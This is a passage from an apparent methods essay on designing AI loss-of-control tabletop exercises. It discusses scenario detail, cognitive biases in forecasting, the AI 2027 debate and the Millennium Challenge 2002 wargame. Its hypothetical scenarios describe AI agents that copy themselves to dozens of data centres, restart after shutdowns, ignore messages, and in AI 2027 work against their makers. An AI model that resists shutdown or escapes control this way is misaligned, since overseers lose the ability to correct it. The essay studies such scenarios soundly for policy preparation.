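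The finding that added detail weakens effects is harder to apply to tabletop exercises, because it compares two versions of a scenario and most exercises have only one. It can still help in interpreting their results. Brutger and colleagues point out that when a vignette contains only two pieces of information, and one of them is the fact under study, respondents get an unrealistically large "dosage" of that fact. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, which was somewhat similar, players knew little about the attack and treated the attacker's identity as decisive. They might well have given attribution less weight if they had been briefed more fully on the state of the power grid, the allies and the markets. A real cabinet would have all of that information, along with a good deal of irrelevant material.

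This gives designers a reason to match the level of detail to the purpose of the exercise. Brutger and colleagues recommend a sparse text for testing whether a fact has any effect and a richer one for measuring how much it matters relative to everything else. A team that wants to know whether officials respond at all to evidence that an AI is copying itself should keep the scenario short. If the team wants to know whether officials would still respond to that evidence during a banking crisis, the scenario has to include one.

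The effect of the key fact in the nuclear experiment did not differ significantly whether the laboratory was in Syria, Bolivia (chosen to be implausible), an invented country called Malaguay or an unnamed country. Names did matter for political endorsements, where Joe Biden and Donald Trump moved opinion more than obscure senators or an invented politician did. By analogy, an exercise could probably use an invented name for the AI company without much loss. But if the scenario has a famous laboratory head recommending a shutdown, players may respond to the person as much as to the recommendation.

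This evidence comes from survey respondents who had no one to argue with and nothing at stake. Reddie, Booth and colleagues point out in *Wargames as Data* (2023) that survey respondents tend to give answers that reflect their ideals more than their likely behaviour. Respondents also never face an opponent who reacts. Officials have expertise, departmental loyalties and colleagues who will remember what they said, and no survey experiment measures how these change the effect of added detail.

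### What people assume when the scenario is silent

Designers can't solve the problem by leaving out everything except the key fact, because players fill in the missing details themselves.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, mainly used an experiment about the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies seldom fight one another. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. People are less willing to attack a democracy, which most obviously suggests that they care about how a country governs itself.

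But Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey found in an earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), that the word "democracy" also made respondents more likely to think the country was wealthy, European, mostly Christian and white, and an ally and trading partner of the United States. Any of those beliefs could make a person reluctant to bomb it. Random assignment doesn't help, because the word itself prompts the beliefs.

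For a fair test, the two versions must leave people's background beliefs the same. Dafoe and colleagues call this information equivalence. If Z is the wording, with 1 for "democracy" and 0 for "not a democracy", and B is what a person believes about everything the wording was not meant to change, the condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every respondent. It fails whenever people use what they know about the world to fill in a scenario. Someone who reads that malaria is common in a country will sensibly guess that it is in the tropics. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed the published scenario experiments and found that only 14 per cent showed any awareness of the problem.

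Researchers tried three remedies, one of which was asking people to consider the situation in the abstract, without thinking of real examples. It did not work. Facilitators often make a similar request at the start of a session, when they ask players to set aside what they know and accept the scenario as given.

Adding details only partly aligned the two groups' beliefs. When the text specified the country's alliances, trade and conventional military strength, the groups came to hold similar beliefs about those things and about closely related matters, such as how likely the country was to hold joint exercises with American forces. But their beliefs about wealth, religion, race and oil reserves stayed as far apart as before.

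The third remedy was to have the key fact come about by chance within the story. In one example, American and Chinese aircraft fly dangerously close. In one version they nearly collide, and in the other they collide and a pilot dies. Since luck made the difference, respondents have no reason to think that China is more aggressive in the second version. This method tended to even out all the background beliefs that Dafoe and colleagues measured between versions, though they warn that such stories can be implausible and that the results may not apply to cases where luck plays no part.

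### An exercise that says only "a rogue AI"

The phrase "a rogue AI" causes the same problem as the one-line scenario described earlier, but worse. Some players will picture a hostile intelligence and others a malfunctioning program. They may argue for an hour about whether to cut the power when they actually disagree about what the AI is.

Dafoe and colleagues could predict what respondents would assume about a democracy because real democracies do tend to be richer and to have certain allies. There are too few real cases of escaped AI systems to support similar predictions, and most players will know of the 2026 break-ins only from the news, if at all. The 2015 draft also mentions that people may fill gaps sensibly but from unrealistic beliefs, perhaps picked up from the media. Many people's ideas about rogue AI seem to fit this description. If so, designers can't work out players' assumptions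 in advance and will have to ask them.

Asking is cheap. After players have written down their first decision, the facilitator can hand round a card with a few questions:

- Who built the system?
- How many copies of it are running?
- What is it trying to do?
- Could a government stop it if it acted today?

A question about copies may put the idea of copies into someone's head, so Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about background beliefs after the main question, though the order made no detectable difference in their pilot.

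The cards would show the designer which gaps to fill. If the players who assumed the AI was unstoppable also voted to cut the power, and the others voted to wait, then the decision depended on the missing fact. The next version should specify that fact, or the organisers should report the two groups separately. If the assumptions vary widely but the decisions don't, the designer can leave the gap open. If the session is meant to draw out experts' views of the problem, the cards might be its most useful product.

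Leaving details out causes more trouble in an exercise that compares two versions. In the comparison mentioned earlier, some groups hear that the AI can be shut down and others hear that it can't. The groups that hear it can't will probably infer that the AI is more capable, more widespread and more hostile, because those are the obvious reasons a shutdown would be impossible. If they then call for military action, nobody can tell which belief led them to it.

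The designers could add a paragraph specifying the AI's abilities and the number of sites. The survey results suggest that players would then agree more about those two things but still differ about the AI's goals. Alternatively, both briefings could describe the same agent and the same emergency cut-off system, housed in a building near a river, with a flood disabling the system the night before in only one of them. The officials would have no reason to think worse of the agent because of the flood, so the comparison would be much cleaner than in the first design. However, the story is a little contrived, and people may respond differently when bad luck disables the cut-off system than when the AI does.

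### The wargamer's trilemma

Reddie and colleagues describe the designer's problem as a trilemma between analytical utility, contextual realism and engagement. Analytical utility is a game's ability to serve as a laboratory for testing an idea, contextual realism is its faithfulness to the real setting, and engagement is how absorbed players become. The term "trilemma" comes from economics, where the three goals exclude one another, but they use it more loosely for goals that conflict to some degree.

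Added detail affects the three differently. Analytical utility suffers first, because every extra option or prompt is another possible cause of a decision, and the designers then need more players and more sessions to separate the causes. But a game can also have too little detail to be useful for analysis. If the designers leave out something that drives behaviour in the real world, such as a minister's fear of the press, their data will be easier to interpret but will describe a situation that never arises.

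Adding detail makes players more engaged up to a point, after which it becomes a chore and they lose interest. A good map, a coherent theme and small narrative touches draw people in, which matters because players who don't care may decide more or less at random. As an example of too much detail, Reddie and colleagues imagine a player who must set policy for a nation and also choose her troops' rations, uniforms and camp layout. How much is too much depends on the players. People who play wargames as a hobby may enjoy complicated rules that would put off a policymaker.

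Contextual realism depends on which details the designers choose. In *Optimizing Contextual Realism* (2023), Ruby Booth of Sandia National Laboratories breaks it down into which elements of reality a game includes, how faithfully it includes them, and which ones it simplifies or omits. By this measure, a 30-page dossier can be less realistic than a single page if it covers the technical layout of every data centre but omits the companies' lawyers, who would shape a real response.

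Booth also points out that whenever a game departs from what players expect, they have to keep the difference in mind as they decide. Details that match the world they know take almost no attention, unlike invented ones. RAND's rule that the present-day world holds unless stated otherwise is therefore convenient and also saves attention. A scenario set in 2031, with a new treaty, a reorganised government and three fictional AI companies, uses up much of the players' attention before the AI has done anything.

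In Booth's procedure for simplifying a game, the designers identify the central question, list every element they might include, divide the list into essentials and "nice to haves", and delete all the nice to haves. They repeat this until the game is simple enough and test it on players. In the one-page scenario from the previous section, which details are essential depends on the question. If the team wants to know whether officials will close data centres before they understand the cause, it needs the 40 sites, the failed shutdowns and the disagreement between the two experts, but it can drop the company's request for secrecy until Friday. If it wants to know when a government would tell the public, the Friday deadline is essential and the exact number of sites hardly matters.

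Three games about cyber conflict handle these trade-offs differently. In the International Crisis War Game, experts on nuclear and cyber matters play a national security cabinet for three hours. The countries are fictional, though players get detailed information about them, and the adversary behaves the same way every time. Reddie and colleagues judge that this game puts analytical utility first. Island Intercept uses the real United States and China in a crisis over Taiwan, with opposing players, capability cards and dice. It does best on engagement, but players may act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing. The third game, by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, combines a fictional state and a scripted rival with realistic briefing packets, which imitate the documents that the US National Security Council uses.

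Players can think of real countries even when a game's countries are fictional. SIGNAL, the game with the Orange, Purple and Green states, was meant to study nuclear escalation in an invented world. Its designers found that players treated the large nation at the top of the map as "Russia" and the region to its west as "Europe", though neither was labeled that way. The shape of the board prompted this gap-filling. Designers who call the rival power in an AI exercise "Country B" should expect players to behave as though it were China.

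The trilemma is useful for arguing about a design, but it is based on its authors' experience and a few examples. Nobody has measured how fast engagement falls as pages are added, or where the best compromise lies. The trilemma also slightly overstates the conflict between the three aims, since a first page of well-chosen facts will usually help with all of them and the conflict begins only after that.

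Other specialists do not seem to regard realism as essential. Wallace and colleagues (2025) ran a three-round Delphi study, in which 16 experts answered a questionnaire and could revise their answers after seeing how the group replied. The experts reached agreement on 29 of 40 features of exercises, and they did not endorse fidelity, or closeness to reality, as essential. The study ran no exercises and measured no effects, so it is evidence only of what these 16 people think. Not endorsing fidelity as essential also does not mean they thought it useless. They may have thought that it matters for some purposes and not others, which would fit the trilemma well. The finding is still a useful answer to a sponsor who assumes that a more lifelike exercise must be better.

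### Whether abstract games make escalation easier

Sparse scenarios may make drastic action too easy. Emery (2021), who studied the political-military games that RAND ran in the 1950s, hypothesized that abstraction makes escalation easier. This is plausible, because a player who moves a counter and uses three points for a nuclear strike has less reason to hesitate than one who has just read about the city it would hit. In a loss-of-control exercise, the equivalent of a strike might be cutting the power to a whole region or bombing a data centre in another country.

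History alone can't settle the matter, because games from different periods and departments also differ in their players, rules and aims. Reddie and colleagues' argument about engagement gives the hypothesis some support. They hold that consequences in a game affect players' decisions only as far as players care about the outcome, and a bare game may leave them indifferent. But indifference leads to careless decisions, which need not be aggressive, since a bored player may just as easily do nothing.

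The nuclear experiment by Brutger and colleagues offers a small piece of evidence that abstraction encourages people to think of weapons purely as tools. If it does, the chance of success should matter more to readers of a sparse text than to readers of a rich one, and it did matter more in the shortened version. But memory explains this equally well, since readers of the long text were worse at recalling the chances of success. The result also concerns how strongly people responded to the weapon's effectiveness rather than how many of them favoured using it. Making the country abstract made no significant difference to that response, although the hypothesis might lead one to expect that it would.

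Detail can also have the opposite effect and push people towards force. The al-Qaeda vignette included an estimate that a bomb in New York could kill 50,000 to 70,000 people, which is unlikely to have calmed its readers. Naming real countries may bring out hostility towards them, a concern Reddie and colleagues raise about players who caricature Washington and Beijing. The effect of added detail on escalation probably depends on whose suffering it describes. A long list of hospitals that an AI has disabled could make officials more willing to bomb a data centre, while a list of hospitals that depend on the data centre could make them less willing.

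The cyber games also do not show how added detail changes players' decisions, because their designers did not compare a bare version with a detailed one. The International Crisis War Game and the Jensen and Valeriano game both use fictional countries to study escalation, and more than 250 people have played the second. Their designers varied the cyber elements of the crisis, such as whether players had a cyber response available.

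A direct test using a loss-of-control scenario would be fairly simple to write. Some groups would read that closing all 40 data centres would cut off 12 hospitals for two days and that about 30 patients would probably die. Other groups would read the same text with the hospitals named and three of the patients described. The organisers would then count how many groups with each version ordered the closure. Both versions need the same numbers, because otherwise players with the fuller version might hold back simply because they knew more about the scale of the harm.

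Testing this effect is difficult because it requires many groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of groups with the bare version order the closure and 30 per cent of groups with the fuller one do. By the standard calculation, a study needs about 42 groups per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. With a dozen players per group, that is about 1,000 people, whereas RAND's ten Viral Uplift sessions involved 119. In a smaller study, each player could read one version and write down a decision privately before any discussion. Each person would then count separately, so 84 people would be enough, or about seven ordinary sessions. This would test whether the wording affects individual officials, but not whether the effect lasts through an hour of argument with their colleagues.

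## How a vivid scenario affects what players think is likely

A player can go along with an invented crisis for two hours and leave with a different opinion of how likely such a crisis is. Officials take that opinion back to their departments, where it may affect budgets and laws, so it matters whether the scenario gave them any good reason to change their minds. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories shift people's estimates of likelihood. Most of their evidence comes from students answering short written questions, and some comes from professionals.

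### Why each added detail makes a story less likely

For any two events A and B, the chance that both happen can't exceed the chance that A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

By the conjunction rule, A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens.

Suppose that in a scenario a set-up mistake releases an AI agent, nobody notices for two weeks, the agent reaches several countries, it restarts after a shutdown, and it ignores all messages. If each of these five details has a 70 per cent chance of being true and none affects the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, even though each detail is more likely than not.

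The details in a real scenario usually affect each other. For instance, an agent that has gone unnoticed for two weeks has had more time to reach other countries. The probability of the whole story is then the chance of the first detail multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it. If the first detail has a 70 per cent chance and each of four later ones has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones are in place, the whole story has a 46 per cent chance. Closely connected details therefore lower the probability less than unrelated ones, but adding a detail can never make the story more likely.

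People tend to find a detailed scenario more convincing than a sparse one, even though it is less likely to happen exactly as described. Exercises can still use detailed scenarios, because they have to pick some story, and a full description of what eventually does happen would also have looked very unlikely beforehand.

### What stories do to estimates

The best-known demonstration is by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), who questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but its average estimate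 was 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which suit very small numbers.)

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. The increase was smaller when the cause was obvious. Forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. People probably think of a price rise anyway when they consider a fall in consumption.

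Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it was. Some students saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and others saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The version with the motive ranked higher, even though it excludes killings for any other reason. In similar problems, motives tended to raise estimates when they were plausible but didn't come to mind unprompted.

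Many explanations of why an AI would resist shutdown fit that description. A player who has never considered the question may find the crisis more believable after reading that the agent "needs to keep running to finish its task". RAND's Robot Insurgency avoided this effect by leaving the motive unspecified, but that led to the guesswork described earlier.

Forecasters who had not thought of Poland learned of a new way a diplomatic break could happen, and could sensibly raise their estimates. The group that read only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of that possibility. The two groups' averages are still inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. Similarly, if officials think loss of control is more likely after playing an exercise, they may have been swayed by a vivid story, or they may have noticed a danger they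 had overlooked.

Imagining an outcome can also make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll reported that people then thought the outcome they had imagined more likely. They had learned nothing new about either candidate, so their estimates are harder to defend than the forecasters'.

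Derek Koehler reviewed this and similar research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people tend to become more confident in a hypothesis when a task requires them to treat it as true, such as explaining why it might be true. During the task, they frame the problem in terms of the hypothesis, interpret evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that supports it. Asking them to explain a different outcome can reduce the effect.

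Players in a tabletop exercise both imagine and explain a crisis, and for much longer than participants did in these experiments. They spend hours treating the crisis as real, and in the debrief they may explain how it came about. Working backwards from the crisis, as some of RAND's groups did, helps players find policies but also resembles the kind of task Koehler describes. The effect on players could be larger than in the laboratory because exercises last longer, or smaller because players argue with colleagues who doubt the premise.

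In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes testing experts with scenario exercises closer to those that planners use. He asked them about the futures of countries such as Canada, then had them break broad possibilities down into more specific ones. This "unpacking" inflated their estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. It most affected the "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes could imagine how almost any of the futures might come about, and they gave each one too high a probability.

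Suppose a group in an AI exercise puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident within five years at 5 per cent. The facilitator then asks about four ways the first such incident might begin, and the group gives 3 per cent each to a set-up error, a stolen model, a disabled monitor and a deliberate release. These four total 12 per cent, so at least one of the group's answers has to change, but nobody will notice if the facilitator never adds them up. Tetlock's result suggests that choosing open-minded players would not prevent the problem.

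### How a stated number pulls later estimates

Anchoring can occur without a story. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65.

Researchers often express the size of the effect as an index:

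anchoring index = difference between the estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

An index of 0 per cent means the anchors had no effect, and 100 per cent means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or about 36 per cent.

The anchoring effect has replicated well when people have to consider the number directly. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. On all four, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by more than one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. But those anchors were true statements, such as that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, so using them was partly reasonable. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Shanks and colleagues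 (2020) tested whether such numbers shift price estimates and found little or no effect.

Expertise reduces anchoring less than one might hope. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents and business students value a house after visiting it and reading an information pack. Different people received different asking prices. Kahneman later calculated that the agents' valuations shifted by 41 per cent of the difference between asking prices, and the students' by 48 per cent. An asking price carries some information, but the agents generally denied relying on it. Other experiments, including Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), found less anchoring among people who knew more about the subject. But estate agents see hundreds of houses sell, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems spreading across the world, so even specialists may have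 little experience to judge a figure in a briefing by.

Exercises should separate players' estimates about the scenario from their estimates about the world. During play, players should use whatever speed of spread the briefing states. That figure becomes an anchor if they later use it to judge how fast a real agent would spread. The scenario's year and death toll can also become anchors. A player who has spent an afternoon on a scenario set in March 2027 may give an earlier date for a real crisis than one whose scenario was set in 2032.

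The published findings from RAND's AI exercises don't include a test of this effect, and its size among officials is unknown. A test would need two versions of the briefing, one in which the number of AI copies doubles every six hours and one in which it doubles every 24. After the debrief, each player would privately estimate the doubling time in a real incident. If the averages were 14 and 20 hours, the index, which is the difference between the averages divided by the difference between the briefed times, would be 6 ÷ 18, or 33 per cent. Players should answer before they discuss the question, because one persuasive colleague could otherwise anchor everyone's estimates.

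### AI 2027 and the case for detail

The most widely read detailed scenario about loss of control is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario is a story rather than an exercise, but the dispute about it covers most of the questions that exercise designers face. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. In late 2027, a committee has to decide whether to slow down after signs that the latest AI is working against its makers. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other, the company slows down and people survive.

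In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland explained the scenario's level of detail. Many people had warned of an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A concrete story gives others something definite to dispute, and it also feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, so he and his co-authors wanted some of the effect that worries psychologists. Lifland said they tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, but sometimes had to choose a detail they thought unlikely. For example, they gave the AI one specific set of goals, although Lifland recalled putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

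*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, argues that detail exposes bad plans. It recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. Someone writing such a story about a slogan like "win the race" has to explain what the winner does next. While drafting its next scenario, the group wanted to include a pause agreed between the United States and China, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology to the scenario, and changed its own policy priorities as a result.

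That is good evidence that detail can reveal a gap in a plan, even if the story is unlikely. If two steps of a plan contradict each other, the plan needs fixing in any situation where both steps matter. A detailed scenario is weaker evidence that a plan would work, because an ingenious writer can make many policies succeed on paper. The paper itself says that a plausible success story is necessary but not sufficient. It also says that writing a scenario can produce false confidence, and that becoming too attached to one story is perhaps the biggest risk.

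Critics think the vividness of AI 2027 made its events seem more likely to readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it a work of fiction that relied more on narrative technique than on forecasting. He compared it with Tversky and Kahneman's "Linda" problem, in which many people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He also complained that the scenario gave no probabilities for its main steps and didn't seriously analyze alternatives, though he acknowledged in a footnote that it has two endings.

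To show how unlikely the dark ending was, Marcus supposed that it needed eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, which gives a total of about one chance in 26 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the total would be 17 per cent. Independence is also a poor assumption here, since an AI that is excellent at research makes several of the later steps easier. Even a tiny probability for this one story would be weak evidence about loss of control in general, which could come about in many other ways. Readers of a detailed scenario can wrongly accept the broad danger because the story is vivid, or wrongly dismiss it because the story is improbable.

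In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who broadly agrees with the scenario, criticizes its timeline for always taking the most plausible next step. This makes the story too smooth. It leaves out wars, scandals and sudden laws because each is unlikely in any given month, although some of them will almost certainly happen. The story also runs too fast, because most such surprises slow a project down more than lucky breaks speed it up.

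In reply to critics, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. A writer who includes only likely events would leave out all three, yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team should probably have included more strange events, even though critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched. Exercise designers face the same choice when they write injects. One solution is to list several unlikely shocks and draw one at random before each session, which keeps the timeline from being too tidy without suggesting that any particular shock is expected.

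Readers easily treat a story as a forecast, as the argument about the date in *AI 2027* shows. When the scenario came out, 2027 was close to its authors' most likely single year for the main events, but earlier than their medians, the dates by which they thought there was an even chance of those events happening. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that events would probably unfold more slowly.

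Many readers took the year in *AI 2027* as a confident forecast. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had implied this confidence. Some had also compared the group's old most likely year with a newer prediction based on medians, which exaggerated how far its views had changed. The medians had moved later, Kokotajlo's to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. The group had stated its uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, and now added a paragraph about it to the foreword. By August its estimates had become slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland conceded that the title *AI 2027* had helped to fix attention on that year.

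The critics are probably right that many people mistook one possible path for a prediction, though press articles and the authors' impressions don't show how many. Nobody measured readers' estimates before and after they read the story, so it is also unclear how much it changed them. Lifland thinks many people were right to become more open to rapid progress. Whether they were right depends on the arguments behind the story, and its vividness doesn't help readers judge those arguments.

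### Contrasting scenarios, recorded estimates and labels

The usual way to keep people from fixating on one story is to present several. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five contrasting scenarios. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI can speed up its own development threefold, which give 512 combinations of answers. It discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also presents five scenarios.

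Research on scenario planning partly supports the remedy of using several scenarios. Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), argued that planners can use one bias against another, because people who are too sure of a single future will take other futures seriously if each comes as a convincing story. In Schoemaker's experiments, students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) likewise found that conflicting scenarios widened people's ranges, but reading scenarios also made them more confident in their forecasts. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not reliably make these experts less confident, though it moved them towards more flexible options.

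Tetlock's results show that people can raise their estimates for several vivid futures until the probabilities add up to more than 100%. A facilitator can catch this by asking players to divide 100 points among all the scenarios plus "something else", so that they have to take points from one future before they give more to another. The "something else" option matters because a set of scenarios is never complete. For example, the Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. Such models therefore always lead to disaster in its set, but this reflects an editorial choice and isn't evidence that they usually would in reality.

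The scenarios also have to differ on the point about which players might become overconfident. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* had two endings partly to avoid suggesting too much confidence in either. But the endings share the same events up to late 2027, so they differ in outcome and not in timing, and readers fixed on the timing. If organisers worry that players will leave convinced that no shutdown can work, they need a second scenario in which one does. Two hours is rarely enough to play both, so half the groups could play each version and then compare results in a joint debrief. The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) offers a longer model, a two-day workshop built around a slow and a fast version of 2030.

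Recording players' estimates before play allows the organisers to see a shift, though it does not prevent one. The wording of the question affects the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger, but 65 per cent of the students gave it a higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25 per cent made this error. When the students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, the rate fell to 11 per cent.

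A card for an AI exercise could borrow that format: "Imagine 100 companies that each run an AI agent like this one for a year. In how many does the agent get out of the company's control? In how many does it get out and also restart after a shutdown?" Players would fill it in on arrival and again after the debrief. Some participants would need to receive the same factual briefing without playing, so that the organisers could tell whether the story itself caused any change. Even then, a rise in the estimates would not show that players had become less accurate, for the reason given in defence of the forecasters, but the organisers would know how much their session had changed opinions.

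Labelling invented facts is easy and honest, and players are entitled to it, but the labels probably do little to reduce anchoring. Everyone in the wheel-of-fortune experiment could see that the number came from a wheel, and it still influenced their estimates. Wilson and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found that warning people about the bias did not remove it. *AI 2027* also suggests that a caveat in a foreword or footnote does little to offset a date in the title. AI Futures Project labelled its next scenario, *AI 2040*, more prominently. The opening describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the full title includes the words "Plan A".

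A label might work better if it gave players an alternative to think about. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people's judgements became less biased when they had to explain another plausible outcome, even one that was not the opposite of the first. In the one-page scenario with the 40 data centres, a note saying only that the number is invented would give players no other number to consider. The note could instead give the numbers from earlier drafts, 3 and 400, and the facilitator could ask in the debrief what would have happened with each.

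## Scripted turns, fixed options and steered outcomes

The order of events, the choices on offer and the facilitator's steering can determine a group's conclusions in advance. Players can question a number in the briefing, but they can do little about a second turn that the designers wrote before the session. Most of the evidence comes from military games, including one that cost $250 million and ended in a public dispute over whether its organisers had rigged it.

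### How a script works

Suppose officials are playing the one-page scenario in which an AI agent is running at 40 data centres. The designers have scheduled the injects in advance. After 30 minutes, a newspaper reveals the incident. After 60 minutes, the agent appears at 60 more sites, and the debrief begins after 90 minutes.

With a timetable like this, every group discusses both publicity and spread, and one facilitator can run the same session ten times. Nobody has to work out consequences on the spot, so the session can be short. But a group that told the public after ten minutes still gets the newspaper leak, and a group that closed all 40 sites still sees the agent at 60 more. The facilitator can explain the new sites by saying that the agent had already copied itself, but the players then learn that their decision made no difference. They also can't discover whether an early shutdown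 would have worked, because the designers decided in advance that it wouldn't.

The simplest script gives players the same second turn whatever they did in the first, as in RAND's sessions. Every group gets the same new facts and can reconsider its first answer in light of them, but doesn't find out what that answer would have led to.

A prepared list of courses of action helps people who are new to the subject and makes answers easy to count, so organisers can report, for example, that seven groups out of ten chose to close the sites. But if the list offers closing every site, closing the worst five or waiting, few players will think of asking the developer to send the agent a new instruction. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) is a guide to how military games fail, from a project by the American research organisation CNA for the US Naval War College. The guide calls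 a scenario artificially constrained when it leaves out realistic options for no reason connected with the game's objectives.

The facilitator keeps the group to the plan, for instance by asking players to assume that a shutdown has failed and move on. This helps a talkative group meet the exercise's objectives, but it can also cut short the most useful discussion. A 20-minute argument among officials about who may legally enter a private data centre may be more valuable than the next inject. Steering can also hurt morale. Weuve and colleagues warn that players who feel they are not in control become frustrated and behave much like bored players, some of whom step out of their roles altogether.

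### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known scripted game, Millennium Challenge, began with a promise of free play. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had required the exercise, which was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and coordination would let American forces win quickly. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, in a mixture of live manoeuvres and computer simulation, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*.

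In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructed the event from the final report and interviews with most of the senior officials. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the United States. A Red team of 90 played a hostile power in the Gulf under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the new ideas. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that Red would be able to win.

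Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. Within about ten minutes Blue had lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier.

Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a landing that was central to the event, and the services could spare the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. So Kernan told the controllers, who ran the game and ruled on results, to refloat the virtual ships. Van Riper (2002) described the decision slightly differently in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report dated 12 August 2002. He wrote that the controllers worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on, and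 counted four ships as destroyed. The Pentagon released part of the report in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

The controllers had also constrained Red earlier. Before the start, they jumped the story forward 17 days, during which Blue's forces reached the Gulf unopposed and Red could not lay mines or attack shipping. They later refused Red's request to shoot down a chartered aircraft because the computer that scheduled Blue's deployment had too little spare memory to change the schedule.

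From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The controllers planned to switch on Red's air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and to switch off any that survived. They forbade Red to fire on the live airborne drop. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, first because such an attack did not fit the character invented for the Red commander, and later because Blue's response would have involved information classified above the exercise's level.

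The controllers went further in scripting events in August. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, they had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location every day until a planned raid removed him on 9 August. By then Van Riper had given up command and become an adviser.

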